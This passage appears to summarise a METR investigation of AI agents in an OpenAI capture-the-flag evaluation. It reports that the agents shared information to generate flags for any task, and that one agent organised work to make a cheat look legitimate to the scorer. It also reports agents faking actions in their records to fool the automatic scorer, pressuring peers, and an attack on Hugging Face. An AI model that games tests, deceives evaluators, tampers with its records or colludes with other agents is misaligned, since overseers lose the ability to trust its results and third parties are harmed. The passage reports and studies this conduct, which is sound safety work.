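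Agents that already have the answers would behave differently under these two motives. To pass, an agent had to submit a secret string, the flag, after obtaining it through a particular flaw in a program. Within hours of starting to share information, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Agents that wanted only the answers could have stopped there, but these continued because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. Many were already confident that the permitted way was impossible.

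METR based this account on the agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another. The way the agents divided the work also supports it. One agent organised much of that work, and most of the tasks it assigned were meant to make a cheat look legitimate to the scorer.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI had not turned on any check of how the agents obtained the flags, so the agents could have submitted them and passed. An observer who knew the real rules but not what the agents believed would have seen that the attack was useless for passing the test, and might have looked for a more unusual motive.

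It is less clear why so many agents helped one another. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances, which seems to contradict the hypothesis that each agent cared only about its own score. But these agents often had little to lose, because those recruiting for the experiments often chose agents with little budget left and pressured some that already expected the scorer to disqualify them. METR attributes their participation to a belief that the work would be broadly useful and a general inclination to help their peers. A researcher suggested that training some agents to collaborate could explain the helping, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

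The investigators acknowledge limits to their confidence. Three people had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

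Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained actions that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests. When METR saw agents reason about tampering with their records, the aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The agents also seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, though METR does not know why. This makes the reasoning more credible evidence of motive, but it doesn't prove that the stated reasons caused the agents' actions.

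A direct test would be to give new agents the same tasks and tell them, truthfully, that the scorer ignores how they obtain the flag. If METR is right about the motive, these agents should submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone. METR could not try this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.
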